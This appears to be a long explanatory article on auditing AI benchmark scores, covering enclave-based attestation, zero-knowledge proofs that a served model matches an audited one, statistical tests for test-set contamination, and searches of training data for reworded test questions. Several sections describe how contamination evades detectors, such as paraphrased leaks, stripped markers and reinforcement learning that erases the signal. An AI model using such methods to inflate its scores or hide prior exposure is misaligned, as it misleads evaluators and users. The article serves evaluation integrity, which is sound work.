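The developer later serves the model to customers from another enclave, which hashes the weights again and will not start if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the customer's prompt, the answer, the model and its audit score. A customer who receives a bad answer could take that statement to a regulator as proof of which model produced the answer.

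This is the most complete way so far to check which model is behind an API. With a hash in a public log, the auditor no longer needs the trusted copy of the model that statistical tests require. But the developer has to serve its customers from enclaves all the time, not just during the audit.

The researchers built a prototype on enclaves from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, and tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. These enclaves run on ordinary processors (CPUs) without the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models, and their memory is small, so the team had to compress the model to a quarter of its usual precision. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy figures below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

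| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running the model in the prototype's enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times the GPU's, but that ratio compares an ordinary CPU outside an enclave ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12). Most of the increase comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, since adding the enclave slightly more than doubled the price.

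Speed is the bigger obstacle for reasoning models. Running the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond sixteen times, at 10,000 tokens an answer, would produce about 32 million tokens. An auditor might well pay the $1,800 or so this would cost in the prototype, but a single enclave would take more than six months to finish. The GPU would take under two days and cost about $38.

Enclaves with GPUs, like the one in the Gemini pilot, should remove most of this gap. Schnabl and colleagues thought a finished system might have an overhead as low as five times, while NVIDIA's figure is under 5%, but neither number comes from an actual audit.

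The last column of the table shows another risk. The compressed model scored about the same inside and outside the enclave, but the uncompressed one scored 7.5 points higher than the enclave version. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to the compression and to a smaller limit on text length. An auditor who had to shrink a model to fit it into an enclave would get a properly attested score for the wrong model. The protocol lets an enclave certify that a small model is a compressed version of a particular large one, but this doesn't show that the two perform equally well.

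The prototype also depends on AWS being honest, because AWS both makes the enclave technology and runs the cloud, and so could cheat without anyone else's help. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers. Someone would then have to break all of the enclaves to forge a result, though breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the weights or the questions.

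### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Auditors can use cryptography to verify a score without trusting any chip maker or cloud company. A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets anyone check that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it, which here are the model's weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to benchmark scores. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The developer first converts the model into a circuit, a very long list of simple equations that all hold only if every step of the arithmetic was right. It then runs the model on each question x in the usual way and publishes

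(x, f(x), π, H(W)),

where f(x) is the model's answer, H(W) is the hash of its weights W, and π is the proof that a model with those weights gives that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the answers with the answer key and calculate the score. A developer that doesn't want rivals to train on its model's answers can wrap everything in a further proof that reveals only the total, at extra cost.

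The same method can check whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. A customer who suspects a substitution can challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the published hash. Proofs are slow, so the provider can answer at once and supply the proof later. Random challenges would keep the provider reasonably honest without requiring a proof for every answer.

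The main drawback is the time and storage needed to produce the proofs. The largest language model in the experiments was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Proving a single step of this model took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a key file of 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

A language model runs one such step for every token it writes, and this design needs a proof of each step. Proving one answer of 10,000 tokens would therefore take about 320 days on the same equipment. Different machines could work on different tokens in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations in the model. Llama 3.1's smallest version has 32,000 times as many parameters as this nanoGPT, so by a rough estimate each token would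 take nearly three years. South and colleagues say that these limits rule out frontier models for now.

Those measurements date from 2024. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible for the coming years. It also describes an approach that needs less computation, in which someone with access to the model recomputes a sample of its answers and compares them with the originals. The comparison is difficult because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, but one research group has built a prototype that copes with this. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing its own prototype for signing a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights.

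Even a proof that took no time or compute would solve only half of the original dilemma, because the developer would have to see the questions to run the model on them. South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, but their method hides the questions from the public, not from whoever computes the proof. An auditor with a secret test would still need an enclave, or would have to retire the questions after one run.

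### A valid proof for a contaminated model

Suppose a developer trains a model on the GPQA answer key and then submits it for an audit. The enclave runs the right weights on the right questions with the approved software, and signs a true statement that the model scored 95%. A zero-knowledge proof would be equally valid, because it shows only that a model with this hash gives these answers, not where the weights came from. Cryptographers are working on separate proofs about training, but those require the developer to commit to its training data as well.

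The Gemini pilot avoided this problem by its choice of prompts. The evidence that Gemini had not seen them is that MLCommons had never given them to any model, the suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, and few working group members had access to them. The enclave kept the prompts secret during the test so that they might still be fit for use on the next model.

This could make hidden tests much cheaper than under the single-use rule that Sculley and colleagues propose. If enclaves are reliable enough to relax that rule, the owner of a small set of expensive questions, such as the FrontierMath holdout, could give the same questions to many models and compare their scores directly.

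Hashes could also show that a company didn't update its model between a competition and MathArena's test. If the company published a hash of its weights before the competition, and an enclave or a proof later showed that those weights produced the answers, the company could not have trained the model on the problems, regardless of its stated training cut-off.

That only works for questions written after the developer published the hash. The questions in GPQA and SWE-bench Verified were public before any current model existed, so an auditor checking a score on either has to look for traces of the test in the model or its training data.

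## Testing a model from the outside for prior exposure

Training leaves traces in a model's behavior that an auditor can look for without seeing the training data. A model trained repeatedly on a benchmark may complete its questions from memory, do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase, or assign a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to any other order. Researchers have built a statistical test for each of these traces.

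The tests an auditor can run depend on their access to the model. Some tests need only the model's answers, which any customer can collect. Others also need token probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next token, and not every API returns them. One test works only if the benchmark's maker prepared for it before publishing the benchmark.

| Test | What the auditor needs | False-alarm rate |
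|---|---|---|
| Finishing truncated questions | Answers | No formula, so newer questions serve as a control |
| Original against paraphrase | Answers, paraphrases and some never-published questions | At most 0.4% in simulations of one audit |
| Planted markers | Answers, and a benchmark marked before release | Exactly calculable |
| Order of the questions | Token probabilities, and a benchmark with no natural order | Chosen by the auditor |
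| Membership inference | Token probabilities, sometimes a second model | No guarantee |
| Self-Critique | Token probabilities for two answers | No guarantee |

### Finishing a question from memory

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each question in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and let them continue. They counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the question exactly, and how often the model then reached the correct answer.

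Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was given only the opening of one question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It reproduced the rest, which concerns perfect powers and 2²⁴, and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors from the same opening.

These are the shares of questions that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
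|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the Qwen model, Qwen scored 2%.

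This is about as clear as evidence of exposure gets. The test has no formula for false alarms, but the newer problems show how often a model can guess an ending it hasn't seen. With no exact completions on LiveMathBench's 100 questions, the true rate there is probably below 3%. The auditor has to cut the questions early enough, though. Given 80% of the text, even Llama completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, which it can't have seen.

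The test misses any exposure that left no near-verbatim memory of the question. A model could pass it after being trained on paraphrases, or after being trained not to recite. Persistent questioning, like OpenAI's on SWE-bench Verified, helps get past refusals. Wu and colleagues also fed the models raw text without the usual chat formatting, which customers of a chat API often can't do.

Wu and colleagues' finding also casts doubt on some research into reasoning. Other groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 even when it rewarded answers at random, while Llama gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was helping Qwen recall memorized answers. They generated new arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them. That fits their explanation, but long arithmetic expressions are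 very different from competition problems, so the kind of task could also have affected the result. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat format.

### Comparing the original with a paraphrase

A model that has memorized the wording of a question should do better on the original than on a paraphrase that needs the same reasoning and has the same answer. An auditor can test for this knowing only which answers were correct. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) develops an audit of this kind and tests how much contamination it misses.

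They write two fresh versions of each benchmark question, changing names and sentence structure but keeping every number and the answer. For each question they calculate

D = (1 if the model solves the original, otherwise 0) − (share of fresh versions it solves).

The average of D over all questions is the public-form advantage. This advantage can appear without prior exposure if the paraphrases are harder to follow. The paper cites a study of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, in which uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases.

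Opoku and Banahene therefore also composed questions that had never been public, wrote two fresh versions of each, and measured the gap on those. They assume that the ordinary gap on the real benchmark differs from this control gap by at most 2 points, an allowance they chose. They claim an advantage only if the margin of error excludes zero both before and after this correction.

Correcting for the control gap adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a model has an advantage of 10 points, give or take 5, and a control gap of 0, give or take 9. The part due to exposure could be anywhere from 5 − 9 − 2 = −6 points to 15 + 9 + 2 = 26 points. The audit would make no claim, even though the raw advantage looks convincing.

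The audit covered five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The estimated advantages ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none met the rule for a claim. The first run cut off many answers at 320 tokens. A longer limit raised Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 71% to 93% but did not change the conclusion.

That result is less reassuring than it seems because, in simulations, the full rule detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. Using only the first margin of error detected it at least 96% of the time, but that test can't distinguish exposure from an awkward paraphrase. The main weakness was the control set, which had only 60 questions for GSM8K and 40 for ARC. With 800 benchmark questions and 200 control questions, the detection rate on GSM8K would rise to 58%.

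### How much a paraphrase audit misses

A bigger audit would still have a more basic problem, which Opoku and Banahene demonstrated by contaminating models themselves. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 training examples that included the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Another 100 questions stayed out of training. They measured how much more accuracy changed on the leaked questions than on the others, and repeated the experiment four times per model. These are the average effects, in percentage points:

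| Model | Original wording | Unseen paraphrases | What the audit sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +24.3 | +15.4 | +8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +12.5 | +4.0 | +8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +46.0 | +36.1 | +9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | +18.0 | +21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | +25.2 | +19.2 | +6.0 |

The models had learned the questions well enough to answer them even when they were reworded, so most of the inflation appeared in both the original and reworded scores and canceled out when the two were compared. On average, the audit missed about 76% of the inflation, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 113%. For StableLM, the audit would have shown an effect in the wrong direction.

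At that rate, ten points of contamination would produce a public-form advantage of only 2.4 points. The audit's margin of error on 200 GSM8K questions was 3.5 to 5.8 points in the first run, so it would probably not detect an advantage that small. A null result puts a limit on how much the exact wording helped, but it is much weaker evidence about total contamination.

The 76% figure may not apply to large models. The four models in the experiment had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the leak was deliberate and concentrated. Part of OLMo's 46 points came from protection against forgetting, since in one run fine-tuning lowered its score by 34 points on the questions left out of training. But larger models are generally better at applying what they learned from one wording of a question to another, which would make the problem worse.

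The ARC version had an even simpler flaw. Its paraphrases changed the question but kept the answer options word for word. When the researchers leaked questions along with the text of the correct option, StableLM gained 49 points on the originals and 51 on the paraphrases, so the audit detected none of the gain. About 20 points of the gain remained even when the options were reworded too.

An earlier attempt had leaked the same questions with a lettered answer, such as "Answer: A." This leak lowered the score on those questions by 18 points, because the audit never showed the letters and ranked the options by how probable their text was. Exposure to questions in one format can therefore leave the score in another format unimproved, or even lower it.

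Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, compared models' scores on intact and garbled questions. In the garbled condition, several copies of a model each delete part of a question, rewrite it and add noise, and another copy answers from their combined output. In the control condition, a single copy passes on the question intact. Several models scored higher in the garbled condition, which the researchers interpret as a sign that scattered clues reactivated memorized material. However, this condition also lets more copies of the model read the original question, and their rewrites may add useful hints. These explanations are hard to tell apart without the same experiment on unseen questions.

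### Markers planted before release

A benchmark's maker can prepare a much stronger test for prior exposure by hiding markers in the file before publishing it. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and is named after the dye that banks pack with cash to mark stolen notes.

The benchmark's maker adds a harmless phrase, such as "Go with your gut feeling," to some multiple-choice questions. The published answer key gives the same randomly chosen letter for every question containing that phrase, whether or not that letter is correct. A model that trains on the file learns to associate the phrase with the letter. The maker repeats this with several phrases, drawing a new random letter for each.

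To test a model, the auditor asks it the marked questions and records its most common answer for each phrase. If that answer is the planted letter, the marker counts as a match. An uncontaminated model may favor certain letters, but the maker drew the planted ones independently of anything the model does. With B markers and K possible answers, its chance of matching at least m of them is

P = Σ (from i = m to B) C(B, i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)^(B − i),

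where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i markers out of B.

With 8 markers and 10 possible answers, the chance of exactly six matches is 28 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9², or about 0.0000227. Seven or eight matches add very little to this, so a clean model has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of matching six or more. An auditor who applied this threshold to 100 clean models would have about a 0.2% chance of falsely accusing any of them. One match is not evidence of contamination, because a clean model has a 57% chance of getting at least one.

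The researchers tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One training pass through part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, raised Llama-2-7B's score from 16.1% to 47.5%. With eight markers in the file, the five contaminated models matched seven or eight, and the clean versions matched at most one. When the researchers mixed the marked questions with more than three times as many others, the contaminated models still matched five to eight.

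The formula limits false accusations, but the test can still miss a contaminated model. Cheng and colleagues did not test contamination during reinforcement learning or in a large pretraining run. A developer could also remove the markers without knowing about them, for example by discarding training questions whose published answer disagrees with that of a strong model. Somebody also has to leave the questions with deliberately wrong answers out of the reported score without telling developers which ones they are.

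The biggest limitation of markers is that they have to be in a benchmark before developers download it. They could protect a successor to GPQA, but nobody can add them to copies of the current version that developers downloaded years ago.

### The order of the questions

An auditor with access to token probabilities can test some existing benchmarks while controlling the false-alarm rate. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including an entire benchmark file. If the file lists its questions in arbitrary order, a model that hasn't seen it should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders. Training on the file may teach the model which question follows which, making the original order more probable.

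Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. The auditor calculates the probability of the file in its published order, then shuffles the questions many times and recalculates. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as likely as the published one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100. An auditor who flags a model only when p ≤ 0.01 will wrongly flag at most 1% of clean models.

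Getting a p-value of one in a million this way would take about a million shuffles. A faster version splits the file into about 50 pieces and shuffles the questions within each. It compares the log-probability of each piece in its published order with the average over the shuffles, then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference is positive. It can reach very small p-values with about 50 shuffles per piece, but its false-alarm rate is only approximate.

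To measure a contamination test's sensitivity, researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The contamination test missed all three sets that appeared once. It detected every set that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In further runs, it became reasonably reliable at about four copies.

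Oren and colleagues also tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The most suspicious result was Mistral on ARC-Easy, with a p-value of 0.001. If all the models were clean, about 30 tests would still produce at least one result that extreme roughly 3% of the time, so the evidence is borderline, as the researchers acknowledge.

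*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model except the base version of Google's Gemma. The models may well have seen those files, but two of the flagged benchmarks contain related items: XQuAD has several questions about each passage, and XRiSAWOZ consists of conversations. If the files keep related items together, even a clean model will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, and the test's guarantee against false positives no longer holds.

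Oren and colleagues suspected that the questions in at least 14 of MMLU's component tests had a meaningful order, which a model might prefer without having seen them. They checked for this by running their contamination test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. If a model that can't have seen the benchmark also prefers the published order, the auditor should discard the result. Benchmark makers could prevent the problem by shuffling their questions before release and saying so.

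The test detects exposure only when the model was trained on the questions one after another in the published order. It can't detect exposure if developers shuffle the questions before fine-tuning or train on each one separately. It also can't detect training on paraphrased questions.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text, which should be lower if the model was trained on it. Min-K% refines this by using only the least probable tokens, because an unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. Other methods compare the model's loss with that of a reference model, to allow for texts that are easy to predict whether or not a model was trained on them.

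Such methods tend to do badly on large pretrained models. A document that appears only once or twice in a huge pretraining run barely changes the model, so its loss on that document depends mostly on how predictable the text is. A 2025 survey by Fu and colleagues, which Opoku and Banahene cite, found that the methods can do no better than guessing on pretraining data. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests of memorization began to succeed only when a text appeared 10 to 30 times.

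Researchers usually measure these methods by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. The AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect method. At an AUROC of 75%, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen questions will catch only about a quarter of the seen ones, if the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

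An auditor could get a stronger result by pooling hundreds of questions, but would need comparable questions that the model definitely had not seen. In experiments, researchers create this comparison by leaving half of a benchmark out of training. In a real audit, the developer may have trained on the whole benchmark, and newer questions may differ in difficulty or style, so the auditor has no theorem that sets the false-alarm rate.

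### Why reasoning models are harder

Reasoning models are harder to test for two reasons. First, they train on long worked solutions that developers seldom publish, so an auditor usually has to measure the probability of the model's own answer instead of the training text. Second, most go through reinforcement learning, which can remove the signal that detectors rely on.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* measured both effects with ten detectors and six mathematics and science benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean examples plus worked solutions to half of each benchmark. They then gave it a short course of reinforcement learning on clean problems. The table shows how well the detectors could separate the two halves of the benchmarks, as an average AUROC:

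| Detector | What it uses | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Comparison with a model trained on similar data | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Loss | Average surprise | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Min-K% | The least probable tokens | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Max-K% | The most probable tokens | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| Ref | Comparison with another model | 65.5% | 58.1% |
| The other five | Various | 49.6–55.8% | 43.6–55.3% |

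Half of the detectors already performed close to the level of guessing before reinforcement learning began. LiRA held up best, but it assumes access to data like the developer's own training data, which an outside auditor won't usually have. When the researchers extended training to 156 steps, Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% fell to about the level of guessing. They note that developers of advanced reasoning models often train for much longer.

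Most of the inflation remained after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the leaked solutions had raised the model's average from 38.4% to 47.2%, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 45.5%. The researchers report 7.1 points of remaining inflation, but that figure is relative to a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. A clean model given the same reinforcement learning scored 40.5%, so 5 points is a fairer estimate.

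They also contaminated four models that could already reason well, by fine-tuning them only on worked solutions to the leaked halves. Average scores rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points, but even LiRA, the best detector, had an average AUROC of only about 60%. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the unseen half of each benchmark as on the seen half, which left little difference between the two for a detector to measure.

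### How reinforcement learning hides the evidence

Most of the detectors depend on a gap in confidence, which one can write as

G = (average surprise at correct answers to unseen questions) − (average surprise at correct answers to seen questions).

G is large in a contaminated model because the model is unusually confident on questions whose solutions were in its training data. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers adds little to this already high confidence but can add a lot on other questions, so G can shrink.

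The study attributes this effect to clipping, a part of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in these experiments. GRPO has the model write a batch of answers and then updates it in small steps. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set amount, clipping stops that token from changing the model further. Developers use clipping to keep training stable. According to the study, it mostly suppresses the influence of unusual correct answers, which are more common on unfamiliar questions. The model's ordinary way of solving those questions then dominates training, and its confidence on them catches up with its confidence on familiar questions.

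An experiment supports this explanation. GRPO cut the Loss detector's AUROC from 75.5% to 61.3% with clipping, but only to 73.3% without it. A simpler training method, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers without clipping, did not reduce the AUROC.

The paper's clipping experiment is better support than its mathematical proof. The proof assumes that the reinforcement learning uses the benchmark's own questions, both leaked and unleaked, but in the experiment where reinforcement learning hid the evidence, it used other problems.

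Extra training does not always hide contamination. The detectors still worked after the researchers continued ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples for four more passes. An auditor might therefore get a useful result from a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning, and the researchers recommend that developers release such copies. Testing that copy wouldn't reveal leaks that happened after it was saved, and the auditor would have to verify that it was an earlier stage of the model on sale.

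### Looking for a rehearsed solution

A model trained on test questions through reinforcement learning may never have been shown a written solution, so measuring the probability it assigns to one makes little sense. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for signs that the model has settled on one way of solving a problem.

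They measure this with entropy, which describes how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of each possible token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Recording it at every token gives a profile of where in the solution the model hesitated.

Low entropy alone isn't enough to detect contamination, because reinforcement learning makes models more certain in general. The researchers' method, Self-Critique, therefore asks for two solutions:

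1. The model solves the problem, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. The auditor shows the model its own solution and asks for a different one.
3. The auditor compares the two entropy profiles and lowers the similarity score if the solutions differ in length.

If the profiles are still very similar, the model probably had trouble leaving a path that training had rewarded.

No existing test set isolated this kind of contamination, so the team built one, called RL-MIA. They mixed half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems into a large collection of mathematics problems and trained models on it by reinforcement learning. They did the same with two sets of generated logic puzzles, which could not have been in earlier training data. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish the problems used in this training from the rest.

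Self-Critique achieved an average AUROC of 70% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 64% on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The best existing method reached 59% and 54%, and most of the others were close to chance. On one set of puzzles, another entropy method from the same team beat Self-Critique by 77% to 67%.

This is progress on a difficult problem, but it's not nearly enough for an audit. A detector with an AUROC of 70% would catch fewer than one in five practiced problems at a 5% false-alarm rate, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. The AIME results use only 30 problems a year, so the 72% for AIME 2025 has a margin of error of about 18 points. The method doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate, and it worked less well when the questions had also leaked into pretraining.

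The test needs less access than one might expect, because the probabilities of the three most likely tokens gave almost the same result as those of the top 50. But the auditor needs these probabilities for the whole solution, so a developer that hides its model's reasoning would have to make an exception for the auditor.

It is also unclear how much this form of contamination affects scores. In the fragility study, adding test questions to a short reinforcement learning run made no significant difference to scores. Adding them to a longer run might, especially on hard problems that the model solves only occasionally at first.

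### What a positive or negative result is worth

Opoku and Banahene's rule flags 5% of models that have a ten-point public-form advantage on GSM8K and at most 0.4% of models that have none. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model is equally likely to have that advantage or none. If the rule flags the model, the probability that it has the advantage rises to about 93%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 49%.

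The planted markers and the order test are both designed to prevent false accusations, so a positive result from either is stronger evidence than a negative one. Six matches out of eight, or a p-value of one in ten billion, is strong evidence that a model trained on a file. It doesn't show how many points the model gained, which the auditor would have to estimate separately, for instance from the gap between the model's scores on old and newly written questions.

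A negative result can support a narrow claim if the auditor has shown that the test detects contamination deliberately added to a similar model. Oren and colleagues did this, and concluded that most of the benchmarks were unlikely to appear more than two to ten times in the training data of the public models they tested. This is useful evidence about verbatim copies in pretraining, but it doesn't cover paraphrases, or exposure during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when a reasoning model is most likely to be trained on test questions again.

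An auditor with only a customer's access to a closed reasoning model can test it for prior exposure to an already public benchmark by truncating or paraphrasing the questions. These tests can catch a careless developer, but they could not justify certifying that the model had no prior exposure. A developer that wants such a certificate will have to let someone examine its training data.

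## Inspecting the training data and proving it is complete

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for test questions directly instead of inferring their presence from the model's behavior. The audit has to establish both that the data contains no test questions and that the developer has shown all the data it used. Software can do much of the searching. Completeness is harder to check, because a developer trying to hide contamination would leave the contaminated data out of what it shows the auditor.

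### What the auditor needs to see

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a fairly small model that the company pretrained on 25 trillion tokens of text, then fine-tuned, then trained further with large-scale reinforcement learning. A person reading around the clock would need more than 100,000 years for the pretraining text alone. The auditor also needs more than text:

| Data | How test material can get in | What to ask for |
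|---|---|---|
| Web pages, PDFs, code | Copies of the benchmark, posts that quote it | The text as the model received it |
| Licensed collections | Textbooks, exam papers, archives | Permission to search them |
| Worked solutions | Solutions to the test problems | Each problem and its origin |
| Reinforcement learning problems | The test tasks themselves | Problems, answer keys and graders |
| Synthetic data | Benchmark questions used as examples | The prompts as well as the results |
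| Outputs of other models | The other model memorized the test | Which model wrote them |

An auditor should ask for all of this at every stage of training, because the stages now overlap. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) documents Soofi S, a model whose pretraining data included the kind of worked examples that developers used to save for fine-tuning. These examples made up 3.5% of the data in the first phase and 8.5% in the second, and an auditor who asked only for the fine-tuning set would have missed them.

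Developers also share datasets. Much of Soofi S's training data came from collections that NVIDIA had published, and some came from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. A contaminated dataset can therefore affect many models, but auditors need to check it only once.

### Searching for the test questions

The search that needs the least computation looks for exact overlap. Software takes every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test question and looks for it in the training data. OpenAI used 13-word runs for GPT-3 and 50-character strings for GPT-4. One unaltered run is enough for a match, so the search also catches copies with a few small changes.

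Rewording defeats it. Take this invented question:

> A full tank holds 240 liters of water and drains at 9 liters per minute. After how many minutes is it one quarter full?

It has 24 words and therefore 12 runs of 13. A verbatim copy in the training data would match all 12. But suppose the data contains this version:

> Water leaves a brimming 240-liter cistern at a rate of 9 liters every minute. How long until only 25% of it remains?

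The answer is still 20 minutes, but the longest run of words the two versions share is "9 liters". Searching for runs that short would produce too many false matches to review. A German translation would share little with the original except the numbers.

The next step is therefore a similarity search. A program called an embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists a and b are is the cosine similarity,

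cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The auditor compares each test question with every passage in the training data and keeps the closest ones.

Many of these candidates will be harmless, since any problem about a draining tank will score fairly high. In the last step, a language model or a person compares each one with the test question and decides whether it gives away the answer.

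Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, carried out this search on Olmo 3, a model whose training data the Allen Institute publishes. They embedded all of its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data and a random 1% of its pretraining text. That came to about 260 gigabytes and took two days on eight H100 chips. Embedding everything would take at most 100 times as long, or about 38,000 chip-hours, at a cost of around $115,000 if each hour costs an illustrative $3. Training Soofi S took about 253,000 hours on a newer chip, so price is not a good reason to refuse a search.

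The reinforcement learning data for one version of Olmo 3 contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error. Even a developer that filters its data can miss verbatim copies, so auditors should begin by searching for exact matches, which takes little compute.

The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge up to 100 candidates per question from each dataset and had a stronger model recheck the pairs it flagged. They found at least one "semantic duplicate" for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces.

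The Codeforces figure is less certain than it looks. In a check against 190 pairs that the researchers labeled by hand, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated passages would produce five or six false matches, and one is enough to mark a problem as contaminated. The second judge presumably removed many of these. On MBPP, about 40% of the sampled candidates counted as duplicates, which is far too many to attribute to error. The true figures could also be higher, because the search left out 99% of the pretraining text. The first judge also missed up to 30% of the pairs in which the training passage covered only part of the problem.

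The definition of a duplicate matters even more. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training example counted as its duplicate was a function that did the same thing by a different method. Any decent programming course covers this, so a model that learned it has learned some programming, and it seems harsh to call that contamination. An auditor should count verbatim copies, reworded questions and equivalent exercises separately, so that readers can decide which to worry about.

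### What the usual filters miss

In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4, then the leading model. Overlap searches did not catch the reworded questions. Yang's team proposed having a language model review the closest matches, which is still the usual remedy.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how well current filters do on the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data. These are the shares that each filter would have removed:

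| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-word match (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

This comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, and the duplicates that remained were the ones most likely to escape a similar filter. Still, a developer's statement that it "decontaminated" its data by matching strings of text is very little evidence that it removed reworded questions.

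The researchers also measured how much such duplicates can raise a score. They fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples each. In the contaminated version, 500 of the examples were new variants of 125 puzzles from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on those 125 puzzles, and 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 that had no duplicates in the data.

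Because of the gain on the second group, auditors may not be able to correct a contaminated score just by dropping the questions that turned up in the training data and recalculating. If duplicates of some questions also raise the score on the rest, the recalculated score will still be too high.

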